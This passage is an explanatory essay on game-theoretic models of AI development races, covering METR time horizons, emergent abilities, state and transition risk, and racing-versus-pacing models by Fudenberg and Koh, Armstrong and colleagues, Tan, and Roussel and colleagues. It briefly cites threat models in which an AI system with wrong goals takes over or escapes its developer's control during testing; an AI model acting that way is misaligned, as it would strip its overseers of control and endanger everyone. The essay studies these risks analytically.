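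These arguments are compatible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five catastrophic risks from AI: takeover by a system with the wrong goals, a person or group using AI to dominate the world, a war to stop a rival from building AGI, accumulating disruptions, and a gradual transfer of power to AI. They argue that these risks rest on such different assumptions that rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others. The risks could also arise at different stages, some long after the first AGI.

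Their list supports the staircase better than either of the simpler shapes, though some of its steps would be gradual. The threshold for the war they describe would depend on what governments believe, and not directly on what AI can do. A country might attack because it believed that its rival was close to AGI, whether or not the rival was.

### How fast capabilities are growing

METR's best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon. To calculate it, METR estimates how long each of a set of tasks takes a human expert and then gives the same tasks to AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. If *t* is the time a task takes a human and *h* the model's horizon, METR's curve has the form

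chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *k* describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works alone for two hours. It usually finishes much faster than a person would.

In METR's original data from 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's plot showed a doubling every four months before METR updated it in November 2026, and the update showed some capabilities still growing exponentially. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. METR (2026) later put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to more than 20 hours. In May 2026 METR warned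 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and in November it added tasks that take people far longer. Even so, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

The speed of this growth is more certain than any single model's horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This uncertainty particularly affects long tasks. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more in the task set it introduced in January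 2026, and had estimated the rest.

Most of the tasks are also tidier than real work, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Models did worse on tasks that required judgment. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI for their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

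Even a perfect measurement of time horizons would not show whether risk rises suddenly or gradually, because that depends partly on the units. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Models could therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The same rise in risk may look sudden on one scale and gradual on another. Developers can avoid this problem by asking how much risk their next model would add, because that is what they must weigh against its benefits.

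### How steady progress can produce sudden danger

Researchers once debated whether capabilities themselves appear suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks, such as adding three-digit numbers, on which small models did no better than chance and larger models suddenly did well. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring. A model that gets most digits of a sum right scores zero if only a perfect answer counts. With partial credit, many of the jumps became smooth improvements.

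Later work supported parts of both positions. Some abilities do seem to appear abruptly as models grow, but researchers can sometimes predict them. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, fell below a certain level, even with scoring that gave partial credit. The same year, Charlie Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on particular tasks and could sometimes predict when a model trained with up to four times as much compute would acquire the ability.

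All-or-nothing scoring can be the right way to measure danger, even though it may be misleading as a measure of progress. Suppose a weapon takes 20 stages to make and one failure ruins the attempt. If the chance of succeeding at each stage with a model's help is *p*, the chance of completing all 20 is *p*²⁰.

| Chance of success at each stage | Chance of completing all 20 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
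| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A tester who scored each stage separately would see the success rate rise modestly from 80% to 95%, while the chance of making the weapon rose about thirtyfold. The real jump may be less sharp, because people can repeat failed stages or find help elsewhere. But the example shows why a smooth trend in time horizons is not evidence against a sudden jump in risk.

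### Thresholds that move

Better defenses can raise any of these thresholds. If companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders more carefully, a novice needs more help to make a biological weapon. If software makers repair flaws faster, an AI needs more skill to break into their systems.

The threshold can also fall. If Kasirzadeh is right that smaller harms wear society down, a model that a healthy society could cope with might later cause a collapse. Relying on AI could also lower the threshold, because systems that ran power grids and hospitals would be harder to switch off. Developers who agreed to stay just below today's threshold could find themselves above the new one in a few years, even if they hadn't improved their models.

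### The risk of staying and the risk of moving

A developer that stops improving its models may still create risk. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) distinguishes between *state risk* and *transition risk*. Goff (2025) explains state risk as the risk per unit of time at a fixed level of technology, such as the chance that somebody will misuse an existing model this year. Transition risk comes from moving to a new level, as when a developer trains a model that might escape its control during the first tests.

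Economists describe state risk with a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that disaster strikes if it has not already. Fudenberg and Koh also use a hazard rate in their model of AI competition. Moving through a dangerous level twice as fast halves the time people are exposed to its state risk. Transition risk may be the same at any speed, because the same risky experiments happen sooner. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), add that speed raises transition risk if the hazard rate grows more than in proportion to the pace of experiments. For example, if doing twice as many experiments in a year made that year four times as dangerous, ten experiments in one year would carry about ten times the total risk of one experiment a year for ten years.

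Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, conclude that if any risky technology already exists, the safest rate of technological growth is usually above zero. Growth can bring better safety technology, and richer societies are willing to spend more on safety. This is a good reason not to assume that a permanent halt is safe, but a weak reason to race to build AI. Their 2024 result concerns faster progress in all technologies, including those that protect people, and assumes that safety policy responds reasonably well. A race to build AI could bring the danger sooner without speeding up the defenses against it.

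The value of a pause therefore depends on what developers do with the time. A pause avoids transition risk while it lasts, but people remain exposed to the state risk from existing models. If researchers use a two-year pause to improve safeguards, both existing models and the next ones may become less dangerous. If they do not, developers will face the same transition risk when they resume, after two more years of state risk.

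State risk also makes a danger threshold harder to recognize after someone has crossed it. In the climate games, the players learned at once whether they had avoided the loss. If crossing the threshold instead creates a 5% chance of catastrophe each year, there is a 77% chance of no catastrophe in the first five years. A developer could cross the threshold, earn a great deal of money and see no sign that it had done anything dangerous, and its rivals would have good reason to follow.

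## A model of two firms racing past a safety line

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model a race between two profit-seeking firms developing the same technology. Every moment that the leader spends past a danger line carries some chance of a disaster that ruins both firms. They wanted to know when such firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. Unlike the students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, who each chose once, these firms can watch each other and change course at any time.

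### The rules

Each firm picks a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its progress so far, so pausing stops capability from growing but never reduces it.

A safety line marks how much capability current safety research and institutions can handle. The line rises at a fixed speed *g*, strictly between 0 and 1, so a firm that keeps racing always passes it eventually. Pacing along the line means developing at exactly speed *g*.

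There is no danger while both firms are on or below the line. Once the more capable firm is above it, both face the same hazard rate, which may jump at the line and may keep rising as the leader moves further above it. The less capable firm adds nothing to the hazard. If the leader pauses above the line, the hazard continues until safety catches up, so the hazard is state risk in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's sense.

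A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, each firm earns profit at the rate

exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

Here α measures how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β how strongly its rival's progress lowers it. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both firms earn more when they advance together. Development costs nothing in the model, so a firm's only possible reasons to slow down are the risk of disaster and the way its rival might respond.

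### What racing and pacing are worth

Firms value a dollar today more than a dollar later, and *r* is the rate at which future profit loses value to them. A stream of profit that grows steadily and could end at any moment is worth

1 / (discount rate + hazard − growth rate)

for each unit of profit it yields now. If both firms race from the safety line, their profits grow at the rate α − β. If both pace, their profits grow at only *g*(α − β), but there is no hazard. With a constant hazard λ above the line, the two courses are worth

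racing forever = 1 / (*r* + λ − (α − β))

pacing forever = 1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β))

If the hazard rises with distance from the line, there is no single λ to put into the first formula. Fudenberg and Koh therefore define the *effective hazard* as the constant hazard that would make racing from the line worth as much as it is under the changing hazard. It is a weighted average of the hazards that racing firms would face, with more weight on early hazards because later profits are discounted and the firms may not survive to earn them.

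In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1, *r* is 3 and *g* is one half. Pacing is then worth 1/2.5, or 0.400, and racing is worth 1/(2 + λ). These values are illustrative, and a unit of time does not represent any calendar period.

| Effective hazard | Value if both race forever | Value if both pace forever | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.400 | Racing |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.400 | Racing or pacing |
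| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | Pacing |

### Two cutoffs

The last column follows from the paper's main theorem, which divides the possible hazards into three regions:

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is stable and permanent pacing is not.
- From there up to (1 − *g*)α, both racing and pacing are stable.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is stable and racing forever is not.

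In the example the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. "Stable" here means that neither firm can gain by changing its strategy alone, whatever position the firms have reached. (Economists call this a Markov perfect equilibrium when the strategies depend only on the current position.)

The lower cutoff comes from comparing what the firms earn when both race with what they earn when both pace. Racing adds (1 − *g*)(α − β) to profit growth but exposes them to the hazard. If the hazard is smaller than the extra growth, both firms earn more by racing. Neither can deter the other from racing, because a firm that starts level with its rival and races forever is sure of at least the racing value. Its rival cannot go faster than speed 1, so it cannot make the competition or the danger worse than in an all-out race.

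The upper cutoff comes from the case where one firm slows down alone. Suppose the leader is on the line and its rival is certain to keep racing. By slowing to speed *g*, the leader gives up (1 − *g*)α of its own profit growth and avoids the hazard until the rival catches up. The rival gives it nothing in return, so the leader sacrifices more than when both slow down, and it will do so only if the hazard is larger still.

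Between the cutoffs, the firms are in a coordination game in which both prefer pacing. Below the lower cutoff, both would choose to race even if they could sign a binding agreement, so they are not in a prisoners' dilemma. The rest of society may not prefer the race, because the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model count only their own lost profits. At a constant hazard of 0.3, the chance of disaster in the first unit of time is 26%, and if the firms never stop, disaster is eventually certain. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about the harm to society would find it easier to pace.

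### Slowing down alone

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle region with an example in which the effective hazard is 0.9. The leader starts on the safety line with a capability of 0.20, and the follower has 0.10. If the leader slows to a speed of one half while the follower races, the follower catches up in 0.2 units of time.

During that time the leader faces no danger, but its profit stops growing because the follower's gains cancel out the effect of the leader's own progress. If the follower never slows down and the leader has to start racing again, the whole plan is worth 0.3396 for each unit of the leader's initial profit, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the beginning. The leader would then have done better to race than to give up its lead for a short period of safety.

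The leader benefits from the same slowdown if the follower paces after catching up. The formula for pacing then gives the leader about 0.370. The leader risks losing 0.005 to gain 0.025, so with these numbers it should slow down if it thinks the follower is more than about 17% likely to join it. In the simple coordination table with two AI developers, a developer needed to be two-thirds sure that the other would hold back before doing so itself. Fudenberg and Koh's leader needs less confidence because it can resume racing as soon as the follower fails to cooperate.

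The ability to respond also keeps pacing stable once it has begun. Each firm can pace as long as both have always paced, and race forever after any departure. The threat to race is believable because racing is itself stable in this region, so carrying it out doesn't go against a firm's own interest. Fudenberg and Koh use this rule to prove that, if the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, permanent pacing is possible exactly when both firms value it at least as much as racing.

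But the best outcome for the firms may not be the safest one. If a firm's own progress raises its profit fast enough to outweigh both discounting and the hazard, the firms can do better by cooperating to take turns racing above the line than by pacing, even though this exposes everybody to disaster.

### When pacing becomes easier

A higher hazard makes pacing easier to sustain. So does faster progress in safety, even though it also makes racing less dangerous. When the safety line rises quickly, firms that pace along it grow nearly as fast as firms that race, so they have little to gain by leaving it. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.75 in the example, the cutoffs fall by half, to 0.25 and 0.5. A constant hazard of 0.6, which previously allowed both outcomes, is then high enough to rule out racing forever.

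However, faster safety progress cannot always rule out racing. If the hazard is zero at the line and rises in proportion to the distance past it, racing remains stable when that slope is small enough, even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

If the hazard grows with distance, patient firms are also more willing to pace, because they give more weight to the severe dangers that come late in a race. If the hazard is constant, patience doesn't affect the cutoffs.

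Whether the firms wait for safety to catch up also depends on where they start. If they are slightly above the line, they can pause until it does. If they are far above it, they keep racing, because waiting would mean giving up too much growth and facing the hazard for too long. With the example's values and a constant hazard of 0.6, two firms that are level with each other will wait at most about 0.04 units of time. At a hazard of 0.9, they will wait at most about 0.12 units. Firms that would have paced along the line may therefore keep racing if they discover it too late.

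### Models that rivals cannot see

So far, each firm has seen its rival's progress as it happens. In reality, AI companies use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag *L* between building a model and deploying it. A model earns profit, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only when its developer deploys it.

A firm that secretly starts racing now has a head start. Its rival sees nothing until the first of the faster models comes out, and by then the firm has built up a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. If both firms race from then on, the rival never catches up. Fudenberg and Koh compare the value of this plan, *B*(*L*), with the value of pacing. The longer the lag, the more valuable cheating becomes, and pacing survives only up to the lag *L*\* at which the two are equal:

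*B*(*L*\*) = 1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β))

This limit applies when the effective hazard is at or above the lower cutoff and the hazard always stays below the upper one. If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the lag is. If the effective hazard has reached the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag, because racing past the line is a bad idea for a firm even if its rival never responds.

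With the example's values and a constant hazard λ, the value of cheating works out as

*B*(*L*) = (1 − *e*^−(1.5 + λ)*L*) / (1.5 + λ) + *e*^−(1.5 + λ)*L* / (2 + λ)

The first part is what the firm earns before its rival's response reaches the market, and the second is what it earns afterwards. Setting the total equal to 0.400 gives the longest lag.

| Constant hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives | Cheater's profit at that point, compared with pacing |
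|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 9% higher |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 84% higher |

At a hazard of 0.6, the firms only slightly prefer pacing to racing, so even a small secret lead tempts them to cheat. At 0.9, a firm gains from cheating only if it can nearly double its profit before its rival can respond.

If the lag is longer than this limit, both firms would still earn more if both paced, but neither can trust the other to do it. Secrecy has turned their coordination game back into something like a prisoners' dilemma. A firm might therefore gain by letting others see its unreleased models, for instance by giving an outside assessor (an "embedded evaluator") continuing access to the company.

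Visibility may not always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a companion paper from July, describes a race in which stopping is permanent and the risk comes from developing the technology, so the risk ends when both firms stop. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither ever goes beyond a certain level of capability, but if the delay is too long, both may race until there is a disaster.

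In a version of the model where each firm also suspects that its rival might never stop, faster news can do harm. Two firms that plan to stop on the same day can each be tempted to continue until they have confirmed that the other has stopped. When news is slow, this is risky because the firm faces a long period of danger while it waits. Faster news shortens that period and so makes waiting more tempting, but if both firms wait, neither stops.

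In one of the paper's numerical examples, each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop at all. Stopping together can work if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, but it fails if the average delay is between about 0.56 and 2.3. Below 0.56, news travels fast enough to make it worthwhile for a firm to stop first and let its rival follow. Somewhat better monitoring could therefore be worse than poor monitoring if the firms distrust each other this much.

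### An extension: firms that do not know the hazard

The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* know where the safety line is and how dangerous it is to cross, but AI developers know neither. *Racing to Ruin* deals with part of this problem. Fudenberg and Koh point out that its known hazard can represent a hidden threshold if disaster comes from developing the technology. It is then as if the firms were moving toward the threshold and knew only the odds of hitting it at each step. If the hazard is constant, the next step is equally dangerous however far they have gone.

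Suppose instead that the firms are unsure about the hazard itself. Fudenberg and Koh do not analyze this case, but the extension below uses the September paper's formulas and the same values for α, β, *r* and *g*.

If both firms know that the hazard above the line is a constant 0.6, racing is worth 1/2.6, or 0.385, and pacing is worth 0.400. Pacing can therefore hold. Now suppose they think it equally likely that the hazard is 0 or 1.2. The average is still 0.6, but racing forever is now worth

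½ × (1/2 + 1/3.2) = 0.406

This is more than the 0.400 from pacing. Whatever its rival does, a firm that races forever gets at least the racing value at each possible hazard, so its expected value is at least the average of the two racing values. Permanent pacing therefore fails, even though the average danger is the same as before. For these firms, an uncertain hazard averaging 0.6 has the same effect as a known hazard of 0.46, which is below the lower cutoff.

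Averaging favors racing because a lower hazard adds more to the value of racing than an equally higher one subtracts. Racing is worth 0.115 more if the hazard turns out to be 0 instead of 0.6, but only 0.072 less if it turns out to be 1.2. At 0.6, a firm is already unlikely to last long enough to collect most of its distant profits, so it has less to lose from a higher hazard than to gain from no hazard, which would let it collect all of them.

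The chances of survival show the same effect. At a known hazard of 0.6, a race has a 17% chance of lasting three units of time without disaster. If the hazard is equally likely to be 0 or 1.2, the chance is 51%, and nearly all of it comes from the case where the hazard is 0. Firms that survived that long could therefore be 97% sure that the hazard was 0.

Demographers know this pattern well. *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026) credits Vaupel and Yashin with showing in 1985 that if people have different but constant risks of death, the average risk among survivors falls over time, because those at highest risk die first. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) makes the related point about discounting that when people are unsure of a hazard, their expected chance of survival no longer falls at a constant rate, even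 if the average hazard is unchanged.

Players in the Magdeburg experiments could treat an uncertain loss as the average loss. An uncertain hazard can't simply be replaced by its average, because its effect on survival builds up over time.

A little uncertainty about the hazard is harmless in this extension. If the hazard is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9, racing is worth 0.390, so the comparison with racing does not rule out pacing. It rules out pacing once the two possible hazards are further apart than about 0.09 and 1.11. As with the range of possible thresholds in the laboratory games, cooperation fails once the range of possible hazards exceeds a certain width.

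A more severe worst case can make pacing possible again. If the firms still see a 50% chance of no danger, racing beats pacing until the other possible hazard reaches about 1.33, which makes the average 0.67. By comparison, a known hazard would only have to reach 0.5.

If the firms are at least 80% sure that there is no danger, no worst case is bad enough to make pacing the better choice. Racing is worth 0.5 if the hazard is zero, so an 80% chance of no hazard is already worth as much as pacing, even if disaster would come almost immediately in the other 20% of cases. The firms accept this risk because they have only their profits to lose. People who valued their own survival, or anyone else's, would not accept a 20% chance of immediate catastrophe on those terms.

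Firms would do better if they could measure the hazard before crossing the line. If the hazard is equally likely to be zero or 1.2, a free and reliable test would let them race safely for a payoff of 0.500 when it is zero and pace for 0.400 when it is 1.2. Their average payoff would be 0.450, compared with 0.406 for racing without a test. But the firms cannot learn about the hazard by pacing alone, because it never appears below the line, so they would need a way to study it without exposing themselves to it.

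The extension keeps the line fixed and known, although a hazard of zero could also mean that the true danger threshold is far higher than the line the firms are watching. It also does not prove that pacing succeeds whenever it is worth more than racing forever, because a firm might have a better way to deviate, such as racing for a while and deciding later.

### What the model leaves out

Fudenberg and Koh's main model has two firms, although frontier AI has more developers. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models any number of laboratories that divide their computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Adding laboratories makes each one less willing to accept a delay in exchange for less danger, because it takes into account a smaller share of the danger it creates. But the ceiling on capability in *Racing to Ruin* still applies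 with more than two firms, as long as each sees immediately when another stops. When one firm stops, each of the others knows that the rest will respond in the same way.

The speed of safety progress, *g*, is a fixed input to the model. The firms cannot raise it by hiring safety researchers, and the safety line rises at the same speed whether they race or pause. In Gan's model, safety research uses some of the laboratories' computing power, and a year of it at the usual level cuts the hazard at every later stage of capability by almost two thirds. The laboratories choose only how much to spend on capability research, because Gan fixes the share for safety at 5%. If a rule raised that share to 25% for all of them, the chance of catastrophe in a race would fall from 75% to about 54%.

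The model also has no government to fine a firm for crossing the line, inspect its computers or force it to stop. Only the other firm's response can punish it. Fudenberg and Koh left government out to find out what the firms would do by themselves. Where firms would not slow down, a rule that binds them all could matter a great deal. In Gan's main scenario, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human scientists, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on research spending, they take 69 months and the chance is about 4%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario, so these figures are not forecasts. When only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk falls much less.

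## Where the climate game stops fitting AI competition

The students in Magdeburg could save money by leaving others to pay, but unlike AI developers, they could not gain anything by getting ahead of one another. AI developers also cooperate by holding back rather than by contributing money, and any one of them might cause the catastrophe that the others had worked to avoid. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) uses a rough scoring system to rank AI as harder to coordinate on than climate change or nuclear weapons, but a single score hides the differences that make cooperation on AI easier.

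The laboratory evidence on how people behave comes from climate games, so it applies to AI only by analogy. The models of AI competition described here show what self-interested players would do under stated assumptions, and none is based on observations of people making such choices.

### One careless developer is enough

In the climate game, some players can make up for another who gives too little. If the threshold is 150 chips and one of the ten players gives nothing, the other nine can still reach it by giving 17 each. AI developers cannot compensate for one another in this way. If nine stop below the danger threshold and the tenth goes past it, the catastrophe still happens, and the nine cannot prevent it by holding back further.

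An agreement among developers is fragile because every developer has to keep it. But while the others keep it, each developer has a stronger reason to do so than the students in the climate game had, since its own choice decides whether anyone crosses the threshold. A student facing a wide range of thresholds could change the risk by only one percentage point per chip.

What a developer gives up by holding back also depends on its rivals, whereas a chip in the climate game cost the same whatever the other players did. A developer loses little if its rivals hold back too, because it keeps its place among them, but it falls behind if it holds back alone. This is why Fudenberg and Koh found a higher cutoff for slowing down alone than for slowing down together.

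*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which the risk of disaster depends only on how careful the winner is. Each of *n* teams has a capability between 0 and *m*, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level builds the first powerful AI. The AI is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise there is a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is at its maximum of 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

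Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *d*, its chance of winning rises by *d*/*m*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing to an equally careful rival, so the cut gains the team *d* × *s* × *e*/*m*. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of *n*, and in those cases the cut adds *d* to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

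*s* = *m* / (*e* × *n*)

If this is greater than 1, every team chooses complete safety. Teams cut more corners on safety when there are more of them and when they dislike one another more. They also cut more corners when *m* is small, because their capabilities are then so similar that a little recklessness can decide the race.

A weak team that knows only its own capability cuts corners to compensate. If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the strongest drops its precautions when the runner-up is close behind. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas, when *m* is 2.

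| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams can lower the risk. If each team knows only its own capability and *m* is large, only the weakest teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals than against one. With *m* at 10 and enmity at 1, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 1.3% to 0.5%.

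Fudenberg and Koh find that firms usually cooperate more easily when they can see each other's models. Information seems to have the opposite effect in Armstrong and colleagues' model because the teams choose their safety level only once, so news that a rival is close can only make them hurry. Firms that can keep responding to each other can also use information to catch and punish a broken promise. An inspection may therefore help by showing whether a rival is keeping to a limit, but it may also reveal how capable the rival is, which could be dangerous.

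### The prize for coming first

Many people who favor racing think the first developer of AGI will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. The climate game has no such prize. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes that even a terrible shared danger may not make anyone wait when such a prize is at stake.

In Tan's model, two players decide when to deploy AGI. Deployment costs *I*, and the AGI is worth *V* if it is safe, which has probability π. If it is not safe, both players lose *D*. The player who comes second receives a share *S* of the value. Their expected payoffs are

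going first = (1 − *S*) × π × *V* − (1 − π) × *D* − *I*

coming second = *S* × π × *V* − (1 − π) × *D*

Both lines include the expected damage, (1 − π) × *D*, so it cancels out when a player compares them. If *S* is less than one half, going first is better whenever *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*) × π), however large *D* is.

For example, suppose the AGI is worth 20 if it is safe, has an 80% chance of being safe, and costs 10 to deploy, while the second player gets nothing. If the damage from an unsafe AGI is 100, going first is worth 16 − 20 − 10 = −14 and coming second is worth −20. A player would rather go first, even though it expects a loss. If the damage is 1,000, the payoffs are −194 and −200, so going first is still better by 6.

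Tan calls the range of values in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". In the example, players deploy once the AGI is worth 12.5, however large the potential damage. To break even on average, the AGI would have to be worth 37.5 if the damage is 100, and 262.5 if the damage is 1,000, so the region widens as the damage grows.

Players who trust their own precautions more than their rival's are even more eager to go first. If a player thinks its own AGI is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%, going first seems to cut the chance of disaster by ten percentage points. If a disaster does damage of 100, that reduction is worth 10, which covers the whole cost of deployment even if the AGI has no other value. Both players can reason this way, although they cannot both be safer. Tan therefore expects that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race by itself and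 might speed it up, because each side would become more anxious to stop the other from getting the technology.

The cancellation depends on what a player expects to happen if it waits. The formula for coming second assumes that the rival deploys at the same moment, with the same risk. If neither deploys, both get 0, which is much better than −14. A player who expects its rival to wait should therefore wait too, and the size of the damage matters again. Tan defends the assumption by saying the race has already begun, so a player has to take its rival's acceleration for granted. The result is a good description of players who no longer expect each other to wait, but it does not show that their expectation is justified.

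Tan proposes changing the payoffs by sharing the prize or making the first player liable for the danger. If the damage is 100, guaranteeing the second player 40% of the AGI's value would delay deployment until it was worthwhile for the two players together. To impose liability, Tan suggests a deposit of twice the damage, which a developer would lose if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. Tan accepts that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin, but a smaller deposit would still make players wait longer.

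### A less valuable victory

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner would get such a large prize. Being one step ahead may not be enough for the winner to dominate its rivals. It might need to be at, say, capability level 30 when they are at 15. Rivals could prevent such a lead by stealing a model or training their own on its outputs, and a government that feared domination might sabotage the leader's data centers. A sudden acceleration in AI research could still create such a lead, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own AI, in which case nobody would win.

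Faster AI development has benefits that have no counterpart in the climate game. A cure for a disease saves more lives if it comes five years earlier, so delay can mean more deaths as well as lower profits. Safety researchers may also learn more from advanced models than from weak ones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept both points but reply that if racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have only half as long to work with each generation of models before the next one arrives. Developers would then reach every level of capability having done less safety work. Laws and treaties also take time, and better AI can speed them up only to a limited extent.

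The earlier payoff tables lowered the value of racing. The final table also raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because countries that cooperate could share safety research, inspect each other and reduce the risk of war.

| Revised payoffs | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a coordination game. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks the chance of B doing the same is more than one-third, although the exact fraction means little because only the ranking of the payoffs matters. The weakest part of the argument is the payoff of 5 for successful cooperation, which depends on inspections and penalties that governments have yet to set up. Without them, racing would still be at least as good as holding back, whatever the other side did.

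### How bad a catastrophe has to be

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster is never worse than losing to the most hated rival. Roussel and colleagues removed that limit. They set the value of winning safely at 1 and let *C*, the harm from losing control of a superintelligence, be as large as a state thinks it is. Each of two states either pauses, which carries no risk, or races, which gives it a better chance of winning but a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins.

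The outcome depends on *C*, on how much the winner gains over the loser, and on how uncertain the technology is. If two equally capable states both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning. Racing alone raises a state's chance to 82% when uncertainty is low, but only to 68% when uncertainty is higher, because luck matters more. The table shows which outcomes are stable for two equal states.

| Winner's advantage and uncertainty | Only both racing | Both pausing or both racing | Only both pausing |
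|---|---|---|---|
| Loser gets nothing, low uncertainty | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| Loser gets 0.3, low uncertainty | *C* below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |
| Loser gets nothing, higher uncertainty | *C* below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |

Roussel and colleagues call these three situations Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. Uncertainty about the technology makes a pause easier here, while uncertainty about the threshold made cooperation harder in the climate games.

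A fourth situation, which they call Subversion, arises when one state is well ahead. Suppose the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both make the same choice, *C* is 2, the loser gets nothing and uncertainty is low. The leader does best to pause whatever its rival does. The weaker state races, because that raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. A leader's caution may therefore encourage a desperate rival to take risks.

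States may also disagree about whether the danger is real. In Magdeburg, uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm, but all the players had the same information about it. Roussel and colleagues leave disagreement for future work, but their formulas show that it can prevent a pause. Suppose two equal states are in the first row of the table, and one puts *C* at 5 while the other puts it at 1. The skeptical state races whatever its rival does. Knowing this, the worried state also does better to race, although it would have paused if its rival had shared its fears.

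Roussel and colleagues think states increasingly see the danger as serious, citing expert statements, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. But most of these come from the United States and its allies, so they are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe, and the model applies only if both sides are worried.

### Why the models disagree

The sharpest disagreement is over whether one side's restraint helps when the other side races. In Tan's model it doesn't, because the rival deploys just as soon and just as dangerously. In Roussel and colleagues' model, two equal states that both race face a 15% chance of catastrophe. If one of them pauses, the chance falls to about 12%, because the careful state still sometimes wins. Even this small reduction justifies pausing alone if the catastrophe is bad enough, whereas in Tan's model pausing alone is not justified however bad the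 catastrophe is.

The models also differ on whether the race can still be avoided. Tan treats it as already under way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that governments were not yet in a real race, because they were investing relatively little in frontier AI and researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries. They decline to say what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race no matter what. They consider such certainty unrealistic, because a rival has less reason to race, and is less likely to, if the state holds back. A payoff table cannot settle this dispute about how governments react to each other.

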